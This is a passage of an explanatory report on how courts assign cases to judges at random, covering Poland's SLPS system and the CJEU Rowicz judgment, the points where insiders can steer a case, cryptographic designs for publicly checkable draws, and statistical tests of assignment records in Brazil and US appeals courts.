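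A president can still use such a posting to change the pool for future cases. If a chamber has four judges and two more join it for six months, each original member's chance of being drawn falls from 25% to 17%. A president who expects an important case then can make an unwelcome judge less likely to get it, without reassigning any existing cases.

### The *Rowicz* case

Most EU judgments on the Polish courts have concerned how judges get their posts. *Rule of Law in the CJEU* (Murray, 2026) describes a dense body of case law on judicial independence that developed rapidly during Poland's rule-of-law crises. In February 2025 the regional court in Warsaw asked the Court of Justice about how cases are assigned to judges. The Court gave the reference an invented name, *Rowicz*.

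The dispute began with two appeals over late payments. The college of the Warsaw court released the judge who had them, and SLPS drew a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* gives the full questions, which come down to whether a bench formed in this way is an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The Warsaw court raised six concerns:

- the college had released the first judge although, in the Warsaw court's view, no statutory ground for doing so existed;
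- a member of the government had developed the software and written the rules for it;
- neither the parties nor the judge could see the source code or check how exposed the system was to errors and manipulation;
- SLPS distributed work unevenly, which could delay cases;
- a judgment by an unlawfully composed bench might be invalid;
- the judge had no way to challenge the college's decision in court.

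The Warsaw court also cited the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, but only an introductory passage that explains why opaque software in the justice system is risky. The act did not apply to these events. SLPS is a random number generator with rules about workload, although CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* described it as powered by AI.

Advocate General Dean Spielmann advised the Court in an opinion on 19 March 2026 that the main problem was what the college could do before the draw. In his view, EU law does not allow a national law to let a college withdraw cases from a judge without stated criteria or reasons, even if the judge agrees. It does allow a random system without human intervention, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He also said that judges need no separate right to sue over their assignments as long as the court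 hearing the dispute can review whether the assignment was lawful.

EU Law Radar supports the focus on the college, writing that "a randomiser applied after an irregular removal launders the irregularity". The record will show a proper random draw, so a party who looks only at that record will not see that the important choice came earlier. The same commentary notes that Spielmann treated the question about the secret code as part of whether the system has adequate safeguards, rather than answering it directly. Parties can normally try to disprove the assumption that officials followed the rules, but they cannot do so here if they are not allowed to inspect the program.

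The Court gave judgment on 15 October 2026 and accepted the Warsaw bench. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports two main points:

- **Reassignment.** If a college releases a judge at that judge's own request and a computer system then reassigns the cases at random, the new bench counts as an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law. This is so even if the judge concerned has no specific remedy against the reassignment.
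- **Transparency.** SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

The transparency point concerns the rules under which the system operates. A secret instruction to leave certain judges out of a draw would plainly violate it, and so would an undocumented power to cancel results. How the standard applies to the source code is less clear, because a program can depart from transparent rules. The ministry could argue that its 46-page description is enough, but a litigant could answer that nobody can rule out interference in a program that no outsider has examined.

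The Court seems to have been more lenient on reassignment than Spielmann, who wanted criteria and reasons even for a withdrawal by consent. *Rowicz* also differs from the Słupsk case because the judge requested the reassignment. It is sensible to treat a judge who volunteers differently from one whose cases a college has taken without consent, since the volunteer is not being punished.

Consent protects the judge much more than the parties, however. In a court of ten judges with equal chances, a favoured judge has a 10% chance of being drawn. If the first judge drawn is someone else and asks to leave, the court draws again from the other nine, and the favoured judge's overall chance rises to 20%. With up to four such requests, it would be 50%. This would take several cooperative judges, and most requests surely have nothing to do with steering. But some judges might be glad to lose a difficult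 file, and a college that grants some requests and refuses others can influence who ends up with it. Requiring written criteria and reasons for these decisions would make this harder, whether or not the judge agreed to leave.

### Who can complain about the composition of a panel

If a judge cannot challenge a breach of the rules on assigning cases, the parties need to be able to. Polish law barred parties from citing a breach of the rules on random allocation and changes to panels when they appealed, so a losing party could not overturn a judgment because an official had broken those rules. The Warsaw court of appeal asked the Court of Justice about this bar in a dispute between two companies, as recorded in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Sprawa C-197/23, S. (Zmiana składu sądu)* (2025). The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket ban, because an appeal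 court must be able to check whether the lower court's panel was lawful.

This judgment makes *Rowicz* easier to defend, because Spielmann's argument for denying judges their own remedy depended on someone else being able to raise the problem. Giving judges a remedy could also let them fight an unwelcome assignment for months while the parties waited.

But the parties often cannot easily tell when a case has been steered. The side that benefits has no reason to object, and the other may know only that the judge has changed. The judge who was removed from the case may know that the college's explanation is false. Spielmann's proposal partly addresses this problem by letting the court review the assignment on its own initiative, so the replacement judge could raise a doubt even if neither party does. That judge would still need to know why the first was replaced, which is another reason to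 require the college to record its grounds.

### Where insiders can act

These examples include six different opportunities to steer a case. Not all of them led to proven misconduct, and officials may have had good reasons for using some of the powers involved.

| Point of influence | What an insider can do | Where the opportunity arose | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Add or remove judges, or change which cases they may hear | Repeated changes to North Macedonia's yearly plan | Every version of the pool, with dates and reasons |
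| Timing | Hold a case until the pool or plan changes | North Macedonia's 860 unassigned cases | The times of filing and of the draw |
| Bypassing the draw | Assign a case by hand | North Macedonia's manual allocations | A list of all cases that have no draw report |
| Other seats | Choose the rest of a panel after drawing one member | Poland's 2025 regulation | The rule for filling the seats, and its author |
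| Repeated draw | Get the chosen judge released and draw again | The release and new draw in *Rowicz* | Every draw in the case, and the grounds for each release |
| Reassignment | Take a case from a judge who already has it | The Słupsk removals and the Slovak court president | The criteria, the reasons and who made the decision |

None of these methods requires tampering with the random numbers, and an insider can combine them. An official might leave a sensitive case unassigned for a month, wait for a new plan that removes three unwelcome judges, and then let the software choose at random from those who remain. The report of that draw would be accurate, so an inspector would have to compare it with the filing date and the previous plan to discover the manipulation.

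## Making the draw checkable by outsiders

An inspector who has every version of the pool and a report of every draw must still trust the court about the random numbers. Even publishing the source code, which Poland withholds, would not remove the need for trust, because outsiders cannot see what the court's server runs. With cryptography, the court can take its random numbers from a process that no single person controls and publish all the inputs to the calculation, so that anyone with a laptop can repeat it and get the same judge.

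### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Stern and colleagues compare a hash to a human fingerprint, which is easy to check against a known person but very hard to trace to an unknown one. It is also very hard to find two people with the same fingerprint. Once a court has published the hash of its list of judges, it cannot later present a different list as the original.

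A digital signature shows who published a file. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If someone later changes a name in a signed list, the check fails.

### The seeds nobody could explain

Being able to repeat a calculation is of little use if one person was free to choose its inputs. The best-known example comes from cryptography. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, adopted a signature standard called ECDSA along with a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects it works with. Each curve came with a "seed", and hashing the seed produced one of the curve's coefficients. Anyone could check that a curve followed from its seed, but not where the seed had come from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security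 Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. People therefore suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

The most popular story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. For the widely used curve P-256, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate it produced became the seed.

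This leaves very little room for manipulation. Someone free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have had about a billion options. The attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 needed about a trillion times as many. Valsorda still cannot explain why roughly half the usable candidates went unpublished, but the estimate allows for that by counting the first 16 rather than only the first.

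Specialists had no serious concerns about the curves even before this. But the speculation lasted more than two decades and, as Valsorda puts it, harmed confidence in sound systems. A one-sentence explanation in 1997 that included the clock times could have prevented most of the speculation.

Manipulation is a greater risk for a court than it was for NIST, because steering a case to a chosen judge takes far fewer attempts than finding a weak curve. An official who wants one particular judge out of seven needs to try seven seeds on average. An explanation that largely clears the NSA of suspicion would not clear a clerk, because a clerk who seeds the generator from the clock can wait a few seconds for a time that gives the desired judge.

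### Three parties and seven judges

One solution is to let the people who distrust one another produce the random number together. In commit and reveal, they first publish sealed random values and open them only when all are sealed. Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, adapted this method to courts from a protocol for tossing a coin by telephone. It has four steps:

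1. The court publishes the case number, the number of the draw within that case, the parties who will take part, and the list of eligible judges in a fixed order.
2. Each party secretly picks a number, called its share, and a long random number, called a mask. It hashes the published details, the mask and the share together, then signs the hash and sends it to the others. This is the seal.
3. Once every party has all the seals, each publishes its share and mask. The others hash them again and check that the result matches the seal.
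4. Everyone adds up the shares, divides by the number of judges and takes the remainder, which gives the position of the chosen judge.

The mask is necessary because a share has few possible values. Without it, in a draw with seven judges, a cheat could hash all seven numbers and see which one matched the seal. The case and draw numbers prevent a party from reusing a seal from an earlier draw.

Suppose a court numbers its seven judges from 0 to 6. The plaintiff's share is 5, the defendant's is 2 and the clerk's is 4. They add up to 11, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so judge 4 gets the case.

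Now suppose that the plaintiff and the clerk are working together. They can agree on their shares, 5 and 4, but they have to seal them before they know the defendant's. The result then depends on the defendant alone:

| Defendant's share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge appears exactly once. If the defendant picked the share at random, each judge has a one-in-seven chance, whichever pair of shares the conspirators chose, so one honest party is enough to keep the draw fair. A longer list can give judges unequal chances, for example by including a full-time judge's name twice and a half-time judge's once.

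If all the participants in the draw collude, they can pick the judge and leave a record that shows no sign of manipulation. Silva and colleagues think this is easy to avoid by including both sides of the dispute. That usually works, but in the friendly Texas suits the plaintiff and the government wanted the same outcome. A court could guard against this by adding a participant with no stake in the case, such as the bar association.

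The design also needs a small repair, because the seal covers the details of the draw, the mask and the share, but not the name of the party that made it. A defendant could copy the plaintiff's seal, sign the copy, wait for the plaintiff to open the original, and then open the copy with the same numbers. Two identical shares always add to an even number, so in a court of ten judges, the defendant and a dishonest clerk could fix in advance whether the chosen judge's number would be odd or even. If the two judges they wanted both had even numbers, their chance of getting one would rise from 20% to 40%. To prevent this, each party can include its name in what it seals, or the court can reject identical seals.

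### The last party to open

A harder problem is that somebody has to open their sealed share last. Suppose two of ten judges favour the defendant, who waits until the others have opened theirs. The defendant can then calculate the result. They can't change their share, but they can refuse to open it and blame a computer crash. Silva and colleagues accept that nothing in the protocol prevents this. They suggest that the court could, for example, start again without the party that refused. But that gives the defendant a second draw, which raises the chance of a favourable judge from 20% to 36%. With an accomplice who can also refuse, the chance rises to 49%.

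Leaving out the missing share and adding up the rest would be worse, because the defendant would know both possible results before deciding whether to open their share. If they chose that share well, at least one of the results would be favourable 40% of the time. If the clerk always opened last, the clerk would have the same power instead.

Penalties are the simplest remedy, because everyone can see who refused. But they have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from a redraw. If a favourable judge raises the chance of winning a $10 million claim by 15 percentage points, a redraw with a 20% chance of getting such a judge is worth 0.2 × 0.15 × $10 million, or $300,000. Few courts would impose a fine of that size on a party whose computer might really have crashed.

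Threshold schemes make the refusal pointless. When five parties seal their shares, each also splits its share into five pieces and gives one to every participant, so that any three pieces are enough to rebuild it. If one party refuses to open, the others rebuild its share and finish the draw. The guarantee is weaker, however, because three colluding parties could rebuild the other shares early and then choose their own to get the result they want. The draw is therefore fair only if most of the parties are honest. With three parties and a threshold of two, a clerk and a plaintiff could cheat together.

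A delay function keeps the guarantee that one honest party is enough. It is a calculation that takes a set time to do but that others can check quickly. A common version squares a number, divides by a huge fixed number, keeps the remainder and repeats this billions of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The court could give the parties five minutes to open their seals and then put the total through a delay function that takes an hour. The last party would have to open or refuse without knowing which judge would be chosen, unless it had a machine more than twelve times as fast as the court expected.

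If the delay is long enough, the parties do not need seals. Anyone can publish a number before the deadline, because nobody can calculate the result in time to choose a number that would steer it. A person who contributes an honest random number therefore does not need to trust the others. *Breeding unicorns* similarly presents a public source of randomness intended to remain secure even if everyone else, including its operator, colludes against the user.

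### Lottery numbers and the spoiled list of 2006

Commit and reveal requires the parties to be online and to cooperate. An institution can avoid this by using random numbers from a source it cannot influence. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, does this to choose the ten voting members of its nominations committee from each year's volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004) sets out the method.

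The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, names a few future public events, such as particular lottery draws, and specifies the exact calculation. After the events, anyone can join the winning numbers into one string and hash it. With 25 volunteers, dividing the hash by 25 and adding one to the remainder gives the first member's position on the list. The same calculation with a second hash and 24 picks the next member from those who are left, and so on.

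The method is safe if nobody can influence the final lottery after the list is fixed. Eastlake argues that anyone who rigged a government lottery would almost certainly be after the prize money rather than a committee seat. This is less reassuring for a court, where a lawsuit may be worth more than the jackpot. Eastlake also wants the last event to be the most random one. If most of the randomness is already public, someone with a little influence over the last number can work out which value would help and try to produce it. Share prices are a poor choice because suspended trading or a change in rounding can cause disputes about which number is right.

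The list is as important as the lottery. Adding or removing a name changes the divisor, which may change the whole selection. Eastlake therefore recommends leaving doubtful names on the list and skipping them if they are drawn.

In 2006 the IETF departed from this advice. The organiser, Andrew Lange, published the list late, and it included a governing board member who was not allowed to serve. The draw, which used share-trading figures, did not pick that person, but Lange removed the name and ran the selection again with the next day's figures, after everyone knew who had won the first draw. He explained the decision in an announcement forwarded by Farber (2006).

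John Klensin (2006), replying on the IETF mailing list, objected that a second draw is unbiased only if someone decides on it before anyone has seen the first result. This objection does not depend on suspecting Lange of favouritism. Under Eastlake's rule the first result would have stood, because the ineligible person had not won. But *RE: Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006), another message from the discussion, points out a separate problem with the late list. Since the list might have changed after the random numbers were known, an organiser could in theory have tried adding different ineligible people until the draw produced the winners they wanted.

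The blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) proposed hashing the random number together with each volunteer's email address to give that person a score, then choosing the volunteers with the top ten scores. Adding or removing one name would then change at most one seat, and the order of the list would not matter.

Replacements are harder to protect from manipulation because, if the draw ranks all the volunteers, everyone knows who is next in line. Eastlake (2024), in a draft update with the same title, notes that a winner can then hand the seat to a known person by declining it. The proposed remedy is a hash chain. Before the draw, the organiser picks a secret number, hashes it repeatedly (say, 20 times) and publishes only the last hash. For each replacement round, the organiser reveals the preceding hash in the chain, which anyone can check by hashing it once. Outsiders cannot predict the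 replacement, but the organiser can, and could quietly tell a winner when to decline so that a particular person gets the seat. A court would do better to wait for new public random numbers.

### Randomness beacons

A lottery may draw numbers only once or twice a day. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes, at fixed times, new random numbers that anyone can check later. NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, though it still labels the service a beta prototype. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists assigning court cases to judges among the beacon's possible uses.

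*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) explains how the design limits what the operator can do. Each release, or pulse, has a timestamp and a signature and includes the hash of the previous pulse, so NIST cannot secretly change an old value. Extra links between distant pulses make this practical to check. Fewer than 200 pulses can connect any two up to 50 years apart, whereas a simple chain would have needed more than two million for 2013 to 2018 alone.

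None of this shows that a number was random when NIST published it. A corrupt insider who knew a court's list could try different values until one gave the desired judge. With ten judges, this would take about ten attempts. The insider might also calculate values ahead of time and sell them. The design allows NIST to include outside values, such as lottery results, to prove that it did not calculate later pulses before those values were known. But other precautions, such as mixing the output of several generators, are "promises" that outsiders cannot verify. NIST has also built a generator from quantum measurements, but such experiments give assurance only to the people running the equipment.

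For this reason Kelsey and colleagues want people to combine beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the next pulse reveals, so several beacons can carry out commit and reveal among themselves every minute. One honest beacon is then enough to protect the draw, although, as usual with commit and reveal, an operator who sees the other values first might withhold its own and blame a power cut.

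The drand network, which a group called the League of Entropy launched in 2019, avoids that weakness by dividing one private key among many independent operators. Every few seconds, they jointly sign the current round number, and the hash of the signature is the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so no operator can influence the result by refusing to take part. If 11 of 20 operators are needed, for example, ten can stop the network for a while but cannot predict or change a value. Eleven who colluded could calculate every future value without anyone else knowing, so users have to trust that fewer than 11 are dishonest.

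### Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin also produces unpredictable public numbers. About every ten minutes, one of many competing computer operators, called miners, adds a block of transactions to a shared record and earns a reward. *Auditable Blockchain Randomization Tool* (Saa and Stern, 2019) proposes that a court send a small transaction labelled with the purpose of the draw. The court would then combine the transaction's identifier with the header of the first block that includes the transaction. If the court sends several transactions for the same draw, only the first to enter the record counts.

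The danger is that a party bribes a miner to throw away blocks that give the wrong judge. Let *q* be the share of judges the party likes and *p* the miner's share of all the computing power. A bribed miner who has just found a block will publish it if it gives a favourable judge. If not, the miner discards it and has a chance *p* of finding the next block as well. Counting all the repeats, the miner ends up publishing a favourable block with probability

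*q* / (1 − *p* + *pq*).

With *p* and *q* both at 20%, this is 23.8%, compared with 20% for an honest miner. Because discarding a block means giving up a reward, the miner would want a bribe of more than 20 block rewards. Each discarded block leads to a fresh draw, which another miner's block may also decide in the party's favour. Counting everyone's blocks, the party's chance of a favourable judge follows the same formula, so the bribe would raise it only from 20% to 23.8%. If the bribed miner had half of Bitcoin's computing power, the party's chance would be 33.3%.

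Saa and Stern's remedy is a delay function, which keeps the miner from seeing the result before other miners publish a competing block. They calculate that a delay of 2 ln 2 (about 1.4) average block intervals, or about 14 minutes for Bitcoin, makes any bribe unprofitable for a miner with less than half of the mining power. The calculation assumes that the miner cannot run the delay function unusually fast and is not also a party to the case. In an ordinary lawsuit the gain is probably too small to justify the bribe, but a court that hears very valuable cases would need the delay, and may also have difficulty explaining to litigants why it needs a cryptocurrency.

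### Draws with secret ingredients

A court that wants to assign a judge the moment a case arrives, without waiting for an outside source of randomness, can use a verifiable random function. The court applies the function to the case number with its private key and gets a random-looking value and a proof. Anyone with the public key can check the proof. Only one value is valid for each case number, so a court that published its public key in advance cannot redraw.

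However, whoever holds the key can calculate the judge for every future case number. An insider could tell a lawyer to file fifth that morning, or delay a case until the right number comes up. To prevent this, the court can combine the case number with a beacon value published only after the number is fixed. The court then has to wait a few seconds or minutes for that value.

Some draws depend on information that a court cannot publish, such as a judge's illness. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll et al., 2017) proposes that an institution commit to its rule and its confidential data beforehand, then publish a zero-knowledge proof with each decision. The proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the announced result, and it reveals nothing else. The paper uses the American lottery for immigrant visas as one example.

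A court could use a similar method to hide which judges are absent. Suppose three of its ten judges are absent for private reasons. The court seals a 1 for each available judge and a 0 for each absent one, using seals that can be added together without being opened. It then opens only the total, which shows that seven judges are available. If the public random number picks the fourth available judge, and that is the sixth name on the list, the court opens that judge's seal to show a 1 and opens the sum of the first five to show a 3. Outsiders learn that two of the first five judges were absent, but not which two. A zero-knowledge proof for each seal shows that it contains either 0 or 1, so the court cannot hide a 5 in one seal and a −4 in another. The method does not prove that a judge had a valid reason to be absent. But the court cannot change its claim after sealing it, and an appeal court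 could later order it to open the seal and produce the evidence.

### If the cryptography fails

All these methods depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve, and AI models have begun to find weaknesses that people missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use, and none of the draws described here relies on HAWK or shortened AES. The October finding about the curve seeds is reassuring for these draws because Silva and colleagues recommend ECDSA, among other signature methods. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to their main rival, but says that quantum-resistant signatures will soon replace them.

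A new attack would not affect every part of a draw equally:

| Part of the draw | What it relies on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and published hashes | A hash function | A party could prepare two shares for one seal and open the better one |
| Signed lists and messages | A signature scheme | Someone could forge a different record |
| drand | Elliptic curves | Anyone could calculate future values |
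| Delay by repeated squaring | Usually the difficulty of factoring a huge number | A party could see the result before the deadline |
| Addable seals for absent judges | Usually elliptic curves or similar mathematics | The court could change who was absent |

Hash functions are the safest of these foundations because quantum computers would weaken them far less than elliptic curves. The choice of function still matters. Eastlake's 2004 method uses an old one, MD5. Two months after the method was published, researchers published a way to make two files with the same MD5 hash. This weakness does little harm when the input is lottery numbers, which nobody can choose, but it would break commit and reveal. Eastlake's 2024 draft replaces MD5 with a function based on SHA-256.

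Secret messages may have to stay secret for decades, but a seal in a draw has to hold only for the few minutes until its owner opens it. Records have to last longer, but a court can protect them by sending a daily hash to libraries, newspapers and the bar association. If someone learned to forge the court's signature in 2040, a forged record dated 2027 would still not match the hash sent out that day. The court could sign new records with a scheme whose security depends only on a hash function.

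### A protocol for one court

A court with a few dozen new cases a day could combine these methods without asking the parties to do anything:

1. **Before the year starts,** the court publishes its assignment rule, a program that carries it out, its public key and the beacons it will use.
2. **When a party files,** the court's system immediately issues a signed receipt with the time and the next case number. The numbers have no gaps, so a missing case is visible.
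3. **At 4 pm,** the court publishes a signed file listing that day's cases, the judges eligible for each and their weights. It sends the file's hash to the bar association and at least one other outside body.
4. **At 5 pm,** NIST's beacon publishes a value. **At 5.05,** drand publishes another. The court has named the exact pulse and round in advance.
5. **For each case,** the program hashes the file's hash, the case number, the number of the draw and both beacon values. It divides the result by the total weight, and the remainder picks the judge.
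6. **The same evening,** the court publishes the results. Anyone can repeat the calculation and has a week to report an error.
7. **If a judge steps aside,** the court publishes the reason or a seal on it, and the case joins the next day's file as draw number two. The first draw stays on record.

An insider at NIST could choose the 5 pm value but would not know the drand value, which comes later. If enough drand operators colluded, they would know their own value in advance but could not change it, and they would not know NIST's when the court fixed the list. Steering a case by tampering with the beacons would therefore require insiders at both. If NIST publishes nothing at 5 pm, the court uses drand alone. If drand is late, the court waits, because that round can have only one value. Neither failure gives anyone a second draw. Urgent cases could follow the same steps in ten minutes.

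This protocol would stop a clerk from secretly redrawing and lawyers from predicting the next judge. It would not stop an official from falsely recording judges as absent before 4 pm, and the calculation would still be correct. The published file would at least preserve the false entry, with a time and a signature, so that anyone could later check it against the judges' calendars.

The calculation also cannot show what happened to the case after the draw. A court president might move it to another judge a month later, or a colleague might take over the decisive hearing, and the record of the draw would still be correct. To notice such a change, someone would have to compare the published draws with the names of the judges who signed the decisions.

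## Testing assignment records for signs of manipulation

Few courts publish a draw that outsiders can repeat. In other courts, anyone who suspects manipulation has to ask whether a fair draw would plausibly have produced the recorded assignments. Statistical tests can help answer this when there are hundreds of similar cases, but they are almost useless for a single case.

### What a test can detect

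A test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise description of what would happen if nobody had interfered. In a court with ten equally weighted judges, the null hypothesis might be that each judge has a 10% chance of getting each case, regardless of who got the others. The analyst then calculates the p-value, the probability that such a process would give a result at least as lopsided as the real one.

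Suppose the court has had ten politically sensitive cases, and an inspector suspects that officials favour one particular judge. An honest draw would give that judge one of the ten on average. It would give the judge at least three 7% of the time, and at least four 1.3% of the time. If the inspector investigates only when the judge has four or more, an honest court will rarely come under suspicion, but a dishonest one will often escape it:

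| Cases steered to the judge | Chance that the judge gets at least four of the ten |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| One | 5.3% |
| Two | 19% |
| Three | 52% |
| Four | 100% |

A test's power is its chance of detecting real manipulation. Here it is very low until officials have steered three cases. A statistical test can't detect one steered case, because the favoured judge had a 10% chance of getting it anyway. If officials steered one sensitive case in a thousand to that judge, 99% of the judge's sensitive cases would still have come through honest assignment.

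Adding more cases to a test helps only if they are cases that someone would have reason to steer. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases are sensitive, and officials steer all ten to one of ten judges. That judge ends up with about 109 cases instead of the expected 100, which is within one standard deviation (9.5), so the total would not stand out. But under random assignment, the chance that one named judge gets all ten sensitive cases is one in ten billion. An insider can also evade a test of totals by swapping each sensitive case for a routine one.

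The choice of comparison group matters more than the number of cases. Whoever decides which cases count as sensitive should not know which judge, reviewer or auditor was assigned to each one. Otherwise they could too easily leave out cases that don't fit the pattern.

### Brazil's Supreme Court

The largest of these studies covers Brazil's Supreme Court, which says it assigns cases at random. The justice who receives a case, called the rapporteur, can decide it alone or take it to a fixed panel of five or the full court. Interest in how cases were assigned grew when the court began hearing cases from Operation Car Wash, a huge corruption investigation, and especially after the rapporteur for those cases died.

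Marcondes and colleagues obtained records of 628,819 cases that the court assigned between February 2008 and July 2017. They analysed the 14 most common classes of case, such as habeas corpus petitions. Chairs can receive unequal shares of cases without manipulation, because chairs sometimes stand empty between appointments and the court's president takes no part in the draw. This could explain why, of 229,036 special appeals of one type, chair 1 received 16.4% and chair 7 only 4.2%.

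To allow for this, the researchers used a multinomial logistic model, which gives each chair a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(chair *j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all available chairs).

A chair's score depends on the class of case. In a second version of the model, it also depends on the chair's share of earlier cases in that class since 2001. The model leaves unavailable chairs out of the sum so that a vacancy is not mistaken for bias. When all 11 chairs are available, each should have a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%, if the draw treats them alike.

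The researchers rejected equal probabilities in every class with the first version, and in every class except precautionary actions (2,569 cases) with the second. Most of the differences were small, however, and few of the probabilities in the first version were above 15%. With so many cases, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. In the class of 229,036 appeals, chance would move a chair's share by only about 0.06 percentage points, so a test would detect a difference of a quarter of a point, which is of no practical use to a litigant.

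Some chairs were noticeably more likely to receive cases in certain classes, but the data cannot show why. The court sends a new case directly to the chair that already has a related one, and the records do not mark which cases were assigned this way. Suppose that a tenth of the cases in some class are related to a scandal that one chair already handles, and that the court draws the rest fairly among the 11 chairs. That chair will receive 10% + (90% × 1/11), or 18.2% of the class. If officials instead secretly steered a tenth of the cases to that chair, its share would also be 18.2%. Chair 6 received exactly that share of one class, writs of mandamus, which is consistent with either explanation.

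Some chairs were also more likely to receive direct challenges to the constitutionality of a law. Related cases are a less convincing explanation here, because the researchers believe such challenges are seldom related to a pending case. But the court says it also considers each chair's current caseload, which was missing from the data as well. The study therefore found unequal probabilities without finding manipulation, and Marcondes and colleagues stress that no analysis of past results can settle whether the court assigned any individual case fairly.

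The court's secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. If the court adjusts the odds for workload and past assignments, as it says it does, the odds should be unequal. In an earlier version of the study, Marcondes and colleagues also rejected a model in which past assignments had no effect, which fits the court's account. If the court published its formula, the researchers could calculate the proper odds for each case and test the assignments against them. According to Silva and colleagues, the court has refused repeated requests for the details, citing secrecy exceptions in Brazil's freedom of information law. They see no technical grounds for the refusal and point out that it prevents the court from dispelling suspicions that may be unjustified.

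### Panels in the American appeals courts

Much of the research on panel effects assumes that American appeals courts form their panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015) tested this assumption in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, using the hearing calendars of all 12 regional courts from September 2008 to August 2013, a total of 10,364 panels. They examined only how the courts grouped judges into panels, not how the courts then matched cases to those panels.

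For each court and year, a computer drew as many random panels as the court had actually formed. Judges who had sat more often that year had a proportionally higher chance of being picked. The program counted the Republican appointees on each panel and repeated the whole exercise 100,000 times. The largest discrepancy was in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states:

| Republican appointees on the panel | Actual panels | Average in the simulations |
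|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 442 |
| One | 900 | 999 |
| Two | 720 | 705 |
| Three | 176 | 155 |

Discrepancies this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Three other courts, the D.C., Second and Eighth Circuits, had p-values between 6% and 9%, which Chilton and Levy counted as evidence against randomness because they had set the threshold at 10%. If all 12 courts drew panels at random, four or more would fail such a test less than 3% of the time. The Ninth Circuit had more single-party panels than expected, while the Second Circuit had fewer.

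An earlier draft made stronger claims. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, pointed out that it ran 12 tests on each court. If the tests were independent, a perfectly random court would fail at least one of them 72% of the time, so more than eight of the 12 courts would be expected to fail by chance. The draft found seven. The published article solves the problem by running one test per court.

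Their other objection is harder to answer. Some courts draw a panel once and have it sit for several days, but Chilton and Levy counted every session as a new panel. Counting one draw three times triples the test statistic, which can turn a p-value of 39% into an apparently significant 3%. When Chilton and Levy removed panels that had already sat together within the previous seven days, 6,675 remained and only the Second and Ninth Circuits still failed the test. If all 12 courts assigned panels at random, there would still be a 34% chance of at least two failing.

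Chilton and Levy prefer their original count because a court that chooses to let some panels sit for longer than others may be departing from randomness by doing so. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall result depend on a definition that could not be settled from the calendars. The Ninth Circuit is the best candidate for a real departure, but if 12 courts all assigned panels at random, at least one would do as badly as the Ninth Circuit does without the repeats about one time in eight.

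Asking the people who run the system can be more informative. The political scientist Matthew Hall telephoned the clerk's office of every federal appeals court for a 2009 article, and several told him that their assignments were not random. Other scholars later cited the article to support the claim that every circuit assigns judges randomly. In *Randomness Reconsidered* (2010), Hall reanalysed the data that Sunstein's group had collected, leaving out the courts without random assignment and allowing for changes in each court's membership. He found a slightly larger overall effect of party than Sunstein's group had, though it appeared in some different areas of law.

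For *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Levy (2017) interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five of the courts and concluded that strictly random selection is "a myth". The courts tried to mix up their judges but also considered efficiency and collegiality, and no two assigned panels in the same way. CA3blog's *Everyone knows panel assignments are random, and everyone is wrong* gives details about one of these courts, the Third Circuit. The court entered judges' holidays and conferences into its scheduling program. It also did not let any two judges sit together more than twice in the same sitting period, so that everyone got to know one another. But some past chief judges had accommodated a judge who refused to sit with a particular colleague, which gave that judge some control over the panels.

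An innocent scheduling rule can change the political balance of panels. Chilton and Levy give the example of a court that allows no more than one senior judge on each panel. If such a court had four senior judges, all appointed by Republicans, and eight active judges, two of them Republican appointees, unrestricted random draws would produce an all-Republican panel 9.1% of the time. Drawing at random from only the panels the rule permits would reduce this to 2.4%. A test would correctly reject the hypothesis of unrestricted draws, even though nobody had manipulated the assignments.

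A court can also pass a test even when its scheduling rules constrain assignments. The Third Circuit comfortably passed Chilton and Levy's test, which measured only party. The court's rules on holidays and its limit on pairings presumably have little to do with party.

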